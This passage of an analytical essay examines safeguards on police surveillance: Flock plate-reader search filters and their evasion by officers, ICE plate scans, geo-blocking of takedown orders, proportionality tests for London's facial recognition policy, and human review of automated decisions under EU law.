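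The police say that neither ICE nor its parent department was among the agencies. ICE could still have got the data second-hand, since the Internal Revenue Service, for one, agreed in 2025 to share data with it. The police also don't know how much data got out. According to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026), their chief said they could not tell which of the searches had found anything.

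According to Local News Matters, the 299 searches were 0.005% of all searches of the city's network in that period, which implies a total of about six million. Each of the 299 also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies, so San Francisco found only its part of a statewide problem.

Piedmont Exedra (2026) quotes Flock's response that authorised users had run the searches and its system had not failed. That is accurate but incomplete. The account was valid and belonged to a Californian agency, so the rule at the start of this section would also have allowed the searches. A form that asked who each search was for might have stopped them, because analysts who didn't know the law had no reason to lie.

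Direct access seems to have been a much larger problem. The San Francisco Standard found that out-of-state agencies searched the city's data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025. A class action against Flock makes a similar claim about a seven-month period, according to SFist (2026). The police now say that no out-of-state or federal agency had direct access, which is hard to reconcile with the Standard's figure.

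### The filter on stated reasons

In May 2025 a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, searched cameras across the country for a woman and entered the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The search reached cameras in Illinois and Washington, where abortion is legal. Flock Safety (2025) says the deputy was looking for a missing person whose family feared she was hurt, and cites the sheriff, who said she was never under criminal investigation. The University of Washington researchers cite later reporting that law enforcement had considered charging her.

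Both accounts could be partly true. An officer can look for a woman both because she may be bleeding and because she may have committed a crime. The Illinois law permits the first purpose and forbids the second, but no field in a search form can separate the two.

After this search became public, Flock checked which outside agencies had used Illinois data. It cut off 47 that had promised in the system to follow Illinois law and had then run several searches for forbidden reasons. Flock caught them only because they had typed the real reasons.

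On 12 June 2025 Flock introduced a filter, which Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) describes. If the stated reason suggests immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the system leaves out every network that has the filter on. Flock switches it on automatically in states with a clear legal ban, and elsewhere each agency decides. In simplified form:

```
for each network in the search:
    if its filter is on and the reason contains a forbidden term:
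        leave the network out
```

Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, writes that officers soon learned to enter "investigation", or even "hehehe", as the reason for a search, and that the system accepted both. A campaign site also found nationwide searches with reasons as short as "inv" and "sus". The filter checks whether the reason contains something forbidden, so it accepts entries that give no real reason.

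A word filter can also miss searches whose stated reason explicitly mentions immigration enforcement. Gadget Review's *Cleveland Flock Surveillance Network Used for Immigration Searches Despite Safeguards* reports 163 immigration-related searches of Cleveland's cameras in the month to 27 January, weeks after the city had supposedly turned its filter on. Some of the reasons contained "I.C.E.", which a filter that looked only for "ICE" would miss, though the city may also have set the filter up wrongly. A word filter can also block legitimate searches, such as one for someone who robbed an immigration lawyer.

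Flock says that the filter does not store or log the searches it blocks, which makes evasion harder to detect. Suppose an officer types "immigration", gets no results from Illinois, and tries again with "investigation". Together, the two searches would be good evidence that the officer gave a false reason, but if the log keeps only the second, an auditor sees nothing unusual.

### The drop-down menu

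In December 2025 Flock added a menu of offence types based on the FBI's crime categories. Thomas (2025), writing for the company in *Offense Type Dropdown*, says officers must now select at least one offence type for every search. The written reason became optional unless the officer picks "Other" or the agency requires it.

The menu of search purposes stopped officers from typing entries like "hehehe" and made searches easier to count. It didn't make the answers any truer, and it made misuse harder to spot, because typed nonsense shows an auditor that something is wrong, while a false "stolen vehicle" picked from the menu looks like any other entry. Marlow similarly criticizes the menu for simply giving police a list of acceptable purposes to choose from.

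Flock Safety also told customers, in an email dated 9 December 2025, that camera owners' logs of outside searches would no longer show the officer's name, the plate or the written reason. The logs would show the searching agency, the date, the offence type and an identifier. Flock said the change would protect active investigations and officers' safety. Thomas's post, published a day later, says that written reasons and case numbers appear in those logs, which conflicts with Flock's description.

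If the email is right, a city could no longer tell that one outside officer had looked up the same plate forty times. Only the officer's own agency could detect this, and it has less reason to check.

Some agencies had never looked at their logs of outside searches. Five Washington cities refused to give these logs to University of Washington researchers, arguing that reports their staff had never reviewed were not public records. Another city said it had no such records because it had never run the reports.

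### The changes of August 2026

By August 2026 The Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of officers searching plate databases for unauthorised purposes, often to follow wives, girlfriends or exes, as Lartey (2026), in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*, reports. Flock then announced changes that its police customers must adopt by 1 January 2027. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, list the main ones:

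- Before each search, the officer must enter a code from the agency's records system that ties the search to a case. Officers can override this in an emergency, but the system flags the override for review.
- Software looks for abnormal search behaviour and locks the user out until the agency has reviewed it.
- The standard period for keeping data falls from 30 days to seven, with longer storage for evidence tied to a case.
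- Each agency can choose the offence types for which outsiders may search its cameras.

Limits by offence type still depend on what the officer selects. A city can block outside searches for immigration offences, but an officer who wants to help ICE can choose another category.

The case code should be harder to fake if the software checks it against the agency's files. Even then, it proves only that a case exists, so an officer could still look up an ex-girlfriend's plate under the number of an open burglary case. In September 2026 police in San Jose, California, said that an officer had looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, and that he had told the cousin where she was. An accusation like hers would normally produce a case number, so the officer might have had a real one to enter. The department fired him, but he did not face criminal charges, partly because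 California's law on unauthorised searches does not cover plate data.

A stronger check would flag any search for a plate that the case file doesn't mention. It would raise many false alarms, since investigators often search for a car before they know whose it is, but a supervisor could review the flagged searches afterwards.

Lockouts rely on behaviour that the system itself records, such as how often an officer searches for one plate. Some evidence suggests that this approach works. In August 2026 the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees accused of searching for friends and relatives and of letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. The department said it had learned of the misuse through Flock's audit function, which was then voluntary.

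Flock generally says that its customers own the data and decide how to share it. It also says that its cameras help police investigate a million crimes a year, that it supports legislation on plate readers, and that the new rules give cities control. The ACLU said the shorter storage period might be a step in the right direction, but that most of the other new rules repeated measures that had already failed. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over the cameras, objected that police officers still decide whom to search for, a decision he said judges should make.

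Frommer's objection could be partly addressed by technical means. A judge's digital signature, like the one in the WarrInt prototype, is an attribute that the officer cannot supply alone. Requiring one for every plate search would slow urgent searches, but a state could require it for searches that cover more than a day or two of someone's movements.

Many of these safeguards exist because one company chose to build them. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer argued that the law should require case numbers instead. Missouri's governor took a step toward this in September 2026 with an executive order requiring officers to state a "legitimate purpose" and agencies to audit searches every month.

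### Random plate scans by immigration officers

Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* (2026) summarises an investigation published on 23 November 2026, which said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers were scanning license plates at random despite privacy limits set by the Department of Homeland Security. Brown (2026), in *Cameras Built to Catch Criminals Are Helping ICE Hunt Immigrants*, reported on the same day that agents had used plate cameras to identify people to deport.

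Agents have described a similar method in court. *Stopping the DMV-to-DHS Data Pipeline* (Marcos, 2026) describes how they drive to a place they consider "target rich", notice a car or driver, look up the plate in the state's vehicle register, and check the owner's name against their own databases. This can take a few minutes. Observers' accounts suggest that it mainly affects Latino men, especially those in construction or landscaping vehicles. In July 2026, Velásquez and Martinez (2026), in *ICE is arresting immigrants on Long Island by surveilling parking lots*, found from court records that ICE was also watching car parks and checking plates on Long Island.

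The privacy limits go back at least to DHS's *Acquisition and Use of License Plate Reader Data from a Commercial Service* (2015), an assessment written before ICE bought access to a national plate database. It said that ICE would:

- use plate data only for open cases, investigations or enforcement actions;
- make officers link each query to a case in order to run it;
- limit searches in immigration matters to five years of past data, unless a supervisor approved more;
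- log who ran each query, for whom, about which plate and why;
- have supervisors review the logs at least every quarter.

Under these rules, an officer must have a case before searching for a car. An officer who scans cars at random has no genuine case number to enter. If officers are running such scans in the commercial database, either the software accepts queries without a case or the officers are entering something unrelated to the car they are checking.

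The assessment applies to commercial databases of where cars have been. It expressly excludes ICE's own cameras and the databases that ICE staff use while working at other agencies, and it sets no rules for looking up an owner in a state's vehicle register. ICE officers now have a phone app that returns a car's travel history and ownership records from a single scan, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's license plate app quietly expands a nationwide surveillance web*. The app can therefore combine a travel history search, which the 2015 rules restrict, with an ownership lookup, which they don't mention.

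A court may settle part of this. Focal News' *ICE Used California DMV Records to Fuel Bay Area Arrests* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 a federal judge ordered ICE to explain whether its agents were unlawfully targeting Latino immigrants in the San Francisco Bay Area by checking license plates in state records and arresting people without valid warrants. The case concerns suspicion and warrants as well as purpose, so the judge could rule against ICE without deciding what the privacy assessment requires.

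### Removing a post in one country or everywhere

A court in one country may order an online platform to remove something that people elsewhere can lawfully read. The platform can then delete it for everyone or hide it only from users in the court's country.

When a country orders a platform to hide a post from users there, the platform needs to know where each user is. It usually looks up the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, in a database that assigns blocks of addresses to countries. If the address is assigned to the country that made the order, the platform withholds the post.

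Estimating location from an IP address can wrongly place a user inside or outside a country. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so someone in Sydney can appear to be in Singapore. A traveller whose mobile provider routes data through its home country may see what people at home see. Company networks can make a whole office appear to be in the country of its headquarters, and location databases can be out of date when an address block changes hands. Still, a platform can estimate a user's country without asking, which it cannot do for a police officer's purpose.

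Courts have differed over whether this is good enough:

| Case | What the authority wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Google v. CNIL*, EU Court of Justice, 2019 | Removal of links from every version of Google's search engine | EU law does not require worldwide removal, but does not forbid it |
| *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*, EU Court of Justice, 2019 | Removal of an insulting post and similar ones | EU law lets national courts order worldwide removal |
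| *eSafety Commissioner v. X*, Federal Court of Australia, 2024 | Removal of a stabbing video for all users | The court refused to extend a temporary worldwide order |

The first case was about the right to be forgotten, which lets people in the EU ask a search engine to drop certain links from searches for their name. France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for removing links only from its European sites. Google had also offered to block the links for searches made from the person's own country. The Court of Justice held that EU law requires removal from all EU versions of the search engine, and measures that prevent EU users from reaching the links or at least "seriously discourage" them. Blocking by location can meet that test even if some people use a VPN. The court added that a national authority may still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against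 freedom of information.

Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, sued over a Facebook post that called her a "corrupt oaf", among other things. The Court of Justice held that a national court may order a platform to remove identical posts and posts with an equivalent meaning. To keep this within what software can do, the court said that equivalent posts must be similar enough for the platform to find them without making its own legal assessment. It also held that the EU's e-commerce directive does not stop national courts from giving such orders worldwide effect, as long as they respect international law.

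The two rulings are compatible, since each leaves the decision about worldwide removal to national authorities. If Austria ordered the worldwide removal of an insult to a politician that is illegal there, the order would also remove it in the United States, where it may be ordinary political comment.

The Australian case tested location blocking more directly. In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service in Sydney, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered X to remove 65 posts that showed the attack. X hid them from users in Australia, but Australians with a VPN could still see them. The law counts material as removed only when no user in Australia can reach it, so a literal reading would have required X to delete the posts for everyone.

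Justice Kennett pointed out that the law required only "all reasonable steps". He thought these did not include deciding what people in every other country could watch, which would conflict with the respect courts owe other countries' legal systems. The Commissioner dropped the case the following month.

In 2025, a tribunal in British Columbia fined X C$100,000 after the company hid an intimate image from users in Canada but left it visible elsewhere. That same year, by contrast, a federal judge in Florida held that the video platform Rumble did not have to obey Brazilian orders to remove accounts, because Brazil had not delivered them through treaty channels.

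The type of harm helps explain the difference between Canada and Australia. A person in an intimate image suffers when anyone sees it, and many countries prohibit such images, so removing them worldwide conflicts with few other countries' laws. News footage of an attack is legal in much of the world and may matter to public debate. Blocking it in one country is therefore usually better than removing it worldwide, even though some people will get round the block.

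### Limits that depend on facts a system can check

University of Washington researchers found three plate reader networks whose records showed no sign of immigration-related searches. They suggested that these networks shared data only within the state, but their own table shows that one of the three, in Kittitas County, listed out-of-state agencies among those it shared with. The researchers also had only one month of that network's search logs.

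The table shows five police departments that supplied search logs and listed no out-of-state agencies in their sharing settings. Mount Vernon and Olympia had no Border Patrol searches and no searches marked as immigration-related in seven months. Lynnwood had some marked as immigration-related, and Prosser and Renton had both kinds. The lists of approved agencies evidently did not control all searches. Renton's settings named 91 organisations whose networks it could search, but its own officers' searches covered up to 6,511 networks.

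Flock's software could have blocked the Border Patrol in Prosser and Renton, because it had the agency's name. For Mount Vernon and Olympia, the logs are good evidence that the Border Patrol did not access the system, but weaker evidence about the purpose of searches, since an immigration search marked "investigation" would not stand out.

This favours laws like California's, which restrict agencies, over laws like Illinois's, which restrict purposes. But California's approach can also block searches in serious cases. The reasons given for San Francisco's 299 unlawful searches included homicide, kidnapping and the sexual assault of a minor. A purpose limit would have allowed most of those searches, while an agency limit forbids them all unless the outside force asks a Californian force to investigate or gets a court order.

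Software needs even less information to enforce a deletion deadline, because it only has to check a record's age. Missouri's order allows records to be kept for 30 days unless they are part of an active investigation, and Wyoming's legislators have considered a limit of three minutes. Under Flock's new seven-day standard, an officer who lies about the reason for a search can normally see a week of someone's movements, compared with the five years that an ICE officer with an immigration case could see under the 2015 assessment.

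## Proportionality: thresholds, location rules and judgement

A program can check a record's age against a deadline, or an agency's name against a list. Proportionality is harder to check because a program cannot look up whether a measure's benefits justify its effect on people's rights. Courts assess proportionality in stages, and London's police have turned several of those stages into conditions, some of them numerical.

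### The stages of the test

British courts use a test that the UK Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat* (2013). Applied to a live facial recognition camera, it has four stages:

1. Aim: whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right. Finding people wanted for violent crimes clearly is.
2. Suitability: whether the camera helps to achieve the aim. It doesn't if nobody on the watchlist is likely to pass it.
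3. Necessity: whether the police could achieve the aim about as well in a less intrusive way, such as by visiting a suspect's home.
4. Balance: whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the people whose rights the camera affects.

Lawmakers can settle the aim in advance by listing permitted purposes, as the EU's AI Act does with three. They can also turn part of the suitability stage into a rule, because past deployments provide figures. Holgate and Farbey cite a statistician's analysis of 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, which scanned about 1.7 million faces. The average deployment scanned some 13,000 people and identified about nine from the watchlist. At least one identified nobody. A force could decide that a site loses its camera after three deployments in a row that identify nobody.

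Necessity is harder to turn into a rule. A program can reject an application until the officer has listed the alternatives, but it can't determine whether a visit to the suspect's home would have worked. Balancing arrests against privacy is harder still, because they have no common unit.

### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, tried to give the last stage a clearer structure. His weight formula compares a right with the aim that competes with it:

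W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

In the numerator, I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, A₁ is how important the right is in the abstract, and R₁ is how reliable the assumptions about the interference are. The denominator covers the aim in the same way, with I₂ as how much the aim would suffer if the authority did nothing. Seriousness and importance are each scored 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). Reliability is scored 1 for a certain assumption, 1/2 for a plausible one and 1/4 for one that is not obviously false. If W is above 1, the right prevails. If W is below 1, the authority may go ahead. If W is exactly 1, the choice is left open.

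Suppose the police want to put a camera outside a railway station for a day. They rate the interference with privacy as moderate (2) and certain (1). They rate the loss to public safety without the camera as serious (4), because the watchlist includes people suspected of violence, but it is only plausible (1/2) that any of them will walk past. If privacy and safety are equally important in the abstract, those two values cancel out, and

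W = (2 × 1) / (4 × 1/2) = 1

A small change in any of these judgements breaks the tie:

| What changes | W | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The interference is only light, because the software deletes unmatched faces at once | 0.5 | Allowed |
| The interference is serious, because the camera also covers the door of a clinic | 2 | Forbidden |
| The police have very little reason to expect anyone on the list | 2 | Forbidden |
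| "Serious" counts as 3 instead of 4 | 1.33 | Forbidden |

The usual objection is that the inputs are judgements, so the arithmetic adds precision without adding knowledge. In the last row, nobody has changed their mind about the camera. US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia made a more basic complaint about balancing in 1988, comparing it to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

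Alexy answers that the formula shows the structure of an argument and was never meant to replace one. Each number stands for a statement, such as "this interference is moderate", that somebody has to defend. That makes the formula a reasonable template for an officer's written reasons. Automating it would be bad, because a program that multiplied default values would give an answer without anyone having made the argument.

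### What South Wales Police left open

Ed Bridges brought the first British test case on live facial recognition, against South Wales Police. He lost in the High Court in 2019 and won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The appeal judges agreed that the interference with his privacy had been proportionate, but found that it failed the separate requirement to be "in accordance with the law". As Holgate and Farbey explain, even a broad power can meet this requirement if clear rules prevent arbitrary use. More intrusive powers need more precise rules. The Court of Appeal considered live facial recognition more intrusive than keeping photographs of people but less intrusive than keeping their fingerprints or DNA.

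South Wales Police had left two things open:

- Who could be on a watchlist. Some categories were objective, such as people suspected of an offence or wanted on a warrant. But the force could also add "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested an officer.
- Where the cameras could go. None of the force's documents contained any criteria.

A single open-ended category, in a policy or in code, makes the carefully defined ones next to it pointless. The court did approve of one feature that is very easy to program, the automatic and almost instant deletion of faces that match nobody. It called this "crucial" and said policies should require it.

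Bridges's lawyers had asked for much tighter limits. They wanted the police to use cameras only where officers reasonably suspected, or saw a real probability, that people they were looking for would be there, and to restrict watchlists to serious criminals. Neither court considered these limits necessary for the use of the cameras to be in accordance with the law.

### London's six conditions

The Metropolitan Police introduced a new policy on 11 September 2024, after accepting that parts of the old one were unclear. According to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, it removed broad watchlist categories such as "associates" of people already listed. Officers may use live facial recognition only if a deployment meets all six conditions:

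| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | A crime or missing-person hotspot; the protection of critical infrastructure, or of a public event under a likely threat; or specific intelligence that someone eligible for the watchlist will be there |
| Watchlist | Only the categories of people that the policy lists for that use |
| Images | Only watchlist images that meet the rules in an annex |
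| Location | For a hotspot, inside it or on an access route within about 300 metres; other limits for the other uses |
| Proportionality | An authorising officer decides that the deployment is proportionate |
| Publicity | Notice in advance, with exceptions for urgent cases and sensitive intelligence, and signs at the site |

The watchlist rules are objective but not very restrictive. At a crime hotspot, the authorising officer approves the main types of offence from eleven groups, including theft, drugs and fraud, and people whom the local command suspects of those offences go on the list. The list also includes people whom the courts want or the police suspect of a serious crime, even if they have no connection with the area. Across the 130 deployments, the lists varied only between 13,419 and 19,199 entries, which suggests that most of the names have no local connection.

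Holgate and Farbey held that adding these people to the list involves no extra intrusion on the innocent. The camera does scan everyone anyway, but false alerts, which also intrude on the innocent, increase in proportion to the length of the list.

The proportionality condition follows the legal test closely. The officer must find that the deployment will probably achieve a policing objective, must refuse it if a less intrusive method would do, and must then decide whether it strikes a "fair balance". The guidance lists sensitive places, including clinics, schools, places of worship and polling stations. Under the guidance, the more people a deployment affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate.

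The police have adopted a stricter standard than the Court of Appeal did for weighing the number of people affected. In *Bridges*, the court called the effect on a passer-by negligible and held that it carried no more weight when other people experienced it too. This makes sense when one person complains about their own rights, but it is an odd way to assess a whole deployment. Arrests increase with the size of the crowd, so if the harm is treated as constant, the largest deployments will always look the most proportionate.

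### How a place becomes a crime hotspot

A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police director who has been responsible for the technology, described the calculation to the court:

1. Analysts lay a fixed grid of hexagons over London, each with sides of 200 metres.
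2. They score every hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes caused, and the number of days on which crimes occurred.
3. They adjust each score for the scores of the surrounding hexagons, so that a cluster of crimes on a boundary still counts.

The policy then defines the top quarter of hexagons in each command area as hotspots. Each hexagon covers about a tenth of a square kilometre, so London has around 15,000 of them, and about 3,800 would be hotspots.

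The threshold is precise but relative. A quarter of the hexagons qualify even in the safest command area, and the police would have just as many hotspots if crime halved across the city. With a fixed threshold, such as a certain number of robberies a year, the permitted area would shrink as crime fell.

The word "or" in the definition also matters, because it allows two different rankings. Take a command area with only eight hexagons and, for simplicity, count crimes without weighting them:

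| Hexagon | Crimes last year | Crimes this year | Rise | In the top quarter for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 404 | 1% | Crime rate |
| B | 300 | 306 | 2% | Crime rate |
| C | 120 | 126 | 5% | |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0% | |
| E | 80 | 84 | 5% | |
| F | 50 | 52 | 4% | |
| G | 20 | 26 | 30% | Rise |
| H | 10 | 20 | 100% | Rise |

Half the area now qualifies as a hotspot, including hexagon H, with 20 crimes, but not hexagon C, with 126. The scores Chiswick described measure the amount and harm of crime but not its growth, so the police seem to apply the definition more narrowly than its wording allows.

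Officers can also rely on intelligence reports or "operational experience" to show that a place is in the top quarter. Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras had mistaken for his brother, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued in their case against the police that this was too subjective. The judges disagreed, reading "operational experience" as the force's collective knowledge, applied to a specific criterion. They contrasted this with the British stop and search power that the European Court of Human Rights condemned in 2010, which officers could use on a hunch. The distinction is fair, but officers are less constrained when they can estimate the top quarter from experience than when they must calculate it.

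### Four figures for one city

Thompson and Carlo's main complaint was that the location rule hardly limited anything. Their expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, and the police produced very different figures for the share of London where cameras could go:

| Figure | Whose | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Utley's first estimate under the new policy | Land inside a hotspot (47%) or within 300 metres of one (38%) |
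| 62% | Utley's revised estimate | Roads and paths inside a hotspot (52%) or in areas that count as access routes (10%) |
| 25% | The police | Land inside a hotspot |
| 7.6% | The police | Land that is inside a hotspot and where a camera could physically go |

Utley calculated the 85% figure from public data, dividing London into squares because he did not have the police's hexagons. Chiswick objected that Utley had counted back gardens, business premises and the Thames. He had also drawn a band 300 metres wide around every hotspot, although the policy covers only access routes within that distance.

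The police then ran their own model. They started with the 25% of London inside hotspots and kept only public spaces, such as roads and footpaths, where they could set up a camera. That left 7.6% of London, which Chiswick still considered an overestimate because the model could not exclude narrow pavements or spots where trees block the view.

Utley responded by commissioning a mapping company to analyse roads, tracks, paths and roadsides, which produced a figure of 62%. The judgment describes this as a share of London, but it appears to be a share of the roads, since roads cover far less than half the city.

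The figures of 62% and 7.6% therefore measure different things. Someone walking through London wants to know what share of the streets could have a camera, and counting houses and rivers in the total area lowers the police's figure without changing that share. About 30% of hotspot land is usable (7.6 divided by 25). If the same were true of the rest of London, about a quarter of all usable space would be inside a hotspot, and this is the police figure to compare with Utley's 52%.

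The "or" in the definition probably explains much of the remaining gap of about two to one. If an area's crime rate were unrelated to how fast crime was rising there, about 44% of areas would be in the top quarter for at least one of the two measures, and the highest possible share is 50%. Utley's estimate of 47% falls between these figures. On this reading, his estimate is higher than the police's because he measured what the policy allows, while they measured what they actually do.

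Holgate and Farbey did not try to reconcile the figures. They refused to admit Utley's reports, for four reasons:

- He had examined only one condition, and the others also restrict where cameras can go.
- The size of the permitted area does not show whether a policy is arbitrary. It followed largely from the choice of the top quarter, which the claimants had not challenged.
- The claimants said that the police could pick almost any busy place, but their lawyers had not asked Utley to study how busy the hotspots were. Chiswick named busy places that did not qualify, including Tate Modern and Tower Bridge. She also gave an example of a quiet hotspot, Thornton Heath, where about nine faces a minute passed the camera, compared with 97 at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush.
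- The claimants accepted that cameras might be justified in some crowded places, such as football stadiums.

The second reason is the most important. A policy that allowed cameras on every street in London, every day, would be foreseeable but excessive. Thompson and Carlo had not asked the court to decide whether London's policy was excessive. The figures would have mattered a great deal in a case about proportionality.

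### What the court did not decide

In April 2026 the judges dismissed the case. They held that the conditions work together to prevent arbitrary decisions and that the guidance on proportionality is an effective safeguard. They said the guidance covers practical situations, such as a camera near a school, and gives officers a structured way to decide. They rejected the claimants' argument that it was only a statement of the law with a request that officers follow it.

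On the legal blog Inforrm, William Page of Birmingham Law School criticised the case as too narrow. The court did not examine whether the police needed to target all the types of offence on their list, or whether any particular deployment was proportionate. Page also called it a missed opportunity that the claimants barely argued racial discrimination. The policy requires officers to consider whether a deployment would affect one group in particular, but he doubted that this would stop them choosing locations in a discriminatory way.

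Some evidence also suggested that the police had not always followed their own rules. Their records for 2023 and 2024 included watchlists of exactly the same size at different locations, which the judges thought was hard to explain as coincidence. Reusing a list would undermine the claim that officers compile each one for a particular place. The judges drew no legal conclusion because the case was about the policy's wording, not how officers applied it.

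They also refused to speculate about permanent cameras, which police now plan to install in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Police tested cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, south London, for six months from October 2025. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. Without a comparison with similar areas, nobody can tell how much of that fall was due to the cameras.

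Thompson said after the ruling that he intended to appeal.

### A new law, and who strikes the balance

Parliament may deal with some of these questions first. On 4 November 2026 the government announced a law under which police use of facial recognition would have to be "intelligence led and proportionate", with officers using it only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". A new watchdog would have the power to seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the law would also cover other public bodies.

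The "could be present" test resembles the limit that Bridges's lawyers wanted, but it is much weaker than requiring reasonable suspicion or a real probability. With more than 15,000 people on an average watchlist, officers could honestly believe that one of them might be in almost any busy street. Requiring a minimum probability, or a minimum number of people whom the police expect to find, would restrict officers more.

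The details are still missing. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would look like. The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament. A week after the statement, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including live facial recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026).

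PROBabLE Futures (2026), a group of academics who responded to the government's consultation, propose sorting uses into low, medium and high risk by criteria such as intrusiveness and the seriousness of the harm. High-risk uses would need permission from an independent regulator. Part of the proportionality judgement would then be made in advance for whole classes of cases, and someone outside the police would make the hardest individual decisions.

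London's conditions do narrow officers' discretion. An officer who wants a camera in a low-crime hexagon needs a reason the policy recognises, and an auditor with the crime scores could check a claim that the place is a hotspot. But thousands of hexagons qualify, and police cannot use the scores alone to decide whether to put a camera in one of them on the day of a demonstration. According to Statewatch, another civil liberties group, London's police first used live facial recognition at a protest in May 2026. Under the policy, an authorising officer had to weigh the chance of finding wanted people against the risk of deterring others from taking part.

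That officer works for the force that wants the camera, whereas the EU's AI Act gives the equivalent decision to a court or an independent authority. Holgate and Farbey cite no case of an authorising officer refusing a deployment. If the police published how many deployments officers refused and why, outsiders could start to judge whether the proportionality condition ever stops a deployment that meets the other five conditions.

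## Human review before action, and border screening

London's authorising officer decides whether to deploy the cameras, and other officers check each alert before they approach anyone. A person's check of a system's output before action is called human review, and legislators rely on it more than on any other safeguard. EU data protection law generally allows an official to decide with a computer's help but restricts decisions that the computer takes alone. Adding an official who approves whatever appears on the screen could turn a restricted decision into an allowed one without changing the outcome, so the restriction's effect depends on what counts as a review.

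### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies and most public bodies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate 2016 directive covers police. Its Article 11 forbids solely automated decisions that harm someone's legal position or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

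Under European data protection regulators' guidelines on Article 22, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if human review is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another way of avoiding the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank had turned down a loan applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

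The German judges who referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. If border officers stopped 98 of every 100 travellers whom a risk program flagged, a lawyer could argue that the program had in effect decided. This is an extrapolation, because the ruling interprets the GDPR and not the police directive, but the two provisions are worded much alike. How often officials depart from a program's results is therefore legally important.

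### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many police and border tools, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust the computer, which worried Citron in 2008. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

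A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 9%. But if the 30% are pairs of faces so alike that they fool everyone, as those of Shaun Thompson and his brother might, the second reviewer will catch none of the first reviewer's mistakes.

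The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A member state can therefore pass a law exempting the authorities whose mistakes lead to arrests and refusals of entry, though these authorities would still have to provide ordinary oversight under the rest of Article 14.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the date for police, migration and border systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards for developers were unfinished. The Act as adopted in 2024 already gave AI components of the EU's large migration databases until the end of 2030 to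 comply if they were in service before August 2027.

### Screening air passengers

Border control has had a human review rule for years. Under a directive of 2016, airlines send the booking records of their passengers to a police unit in each member state. The records contain names, itineraries, payment details and baggage information, among other things. The unit then works through these steps:

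1. Software compares each record with databases of wanted people and stolen documents, and with criteria that the unit has set in advance. A criterion might combine a route that drug couriers use with a ticket bought in cash the day before.
2. A member of staff reviews every hit individually, "by non-automated means". Belgium's law allows 24 hours for this.
3. The unit passes confirmed hits to the police or customs, who might question the passenger at the airport or make an arrest.

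The EU Passenger Name Record Directive forbids using data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation (European Law Blog, *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*).

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the scheme. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union let the directive stand but limited its powers to what is "strictly necessary", according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). Much of the judgment is about making human review more than a formality. Member states must set clear, precise and objective criteria that staff can use to verify a hit, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. The preset criteria must consider facts that point to innocence as well as guilt. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must, where necessary, prefer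 the reviewer's result.

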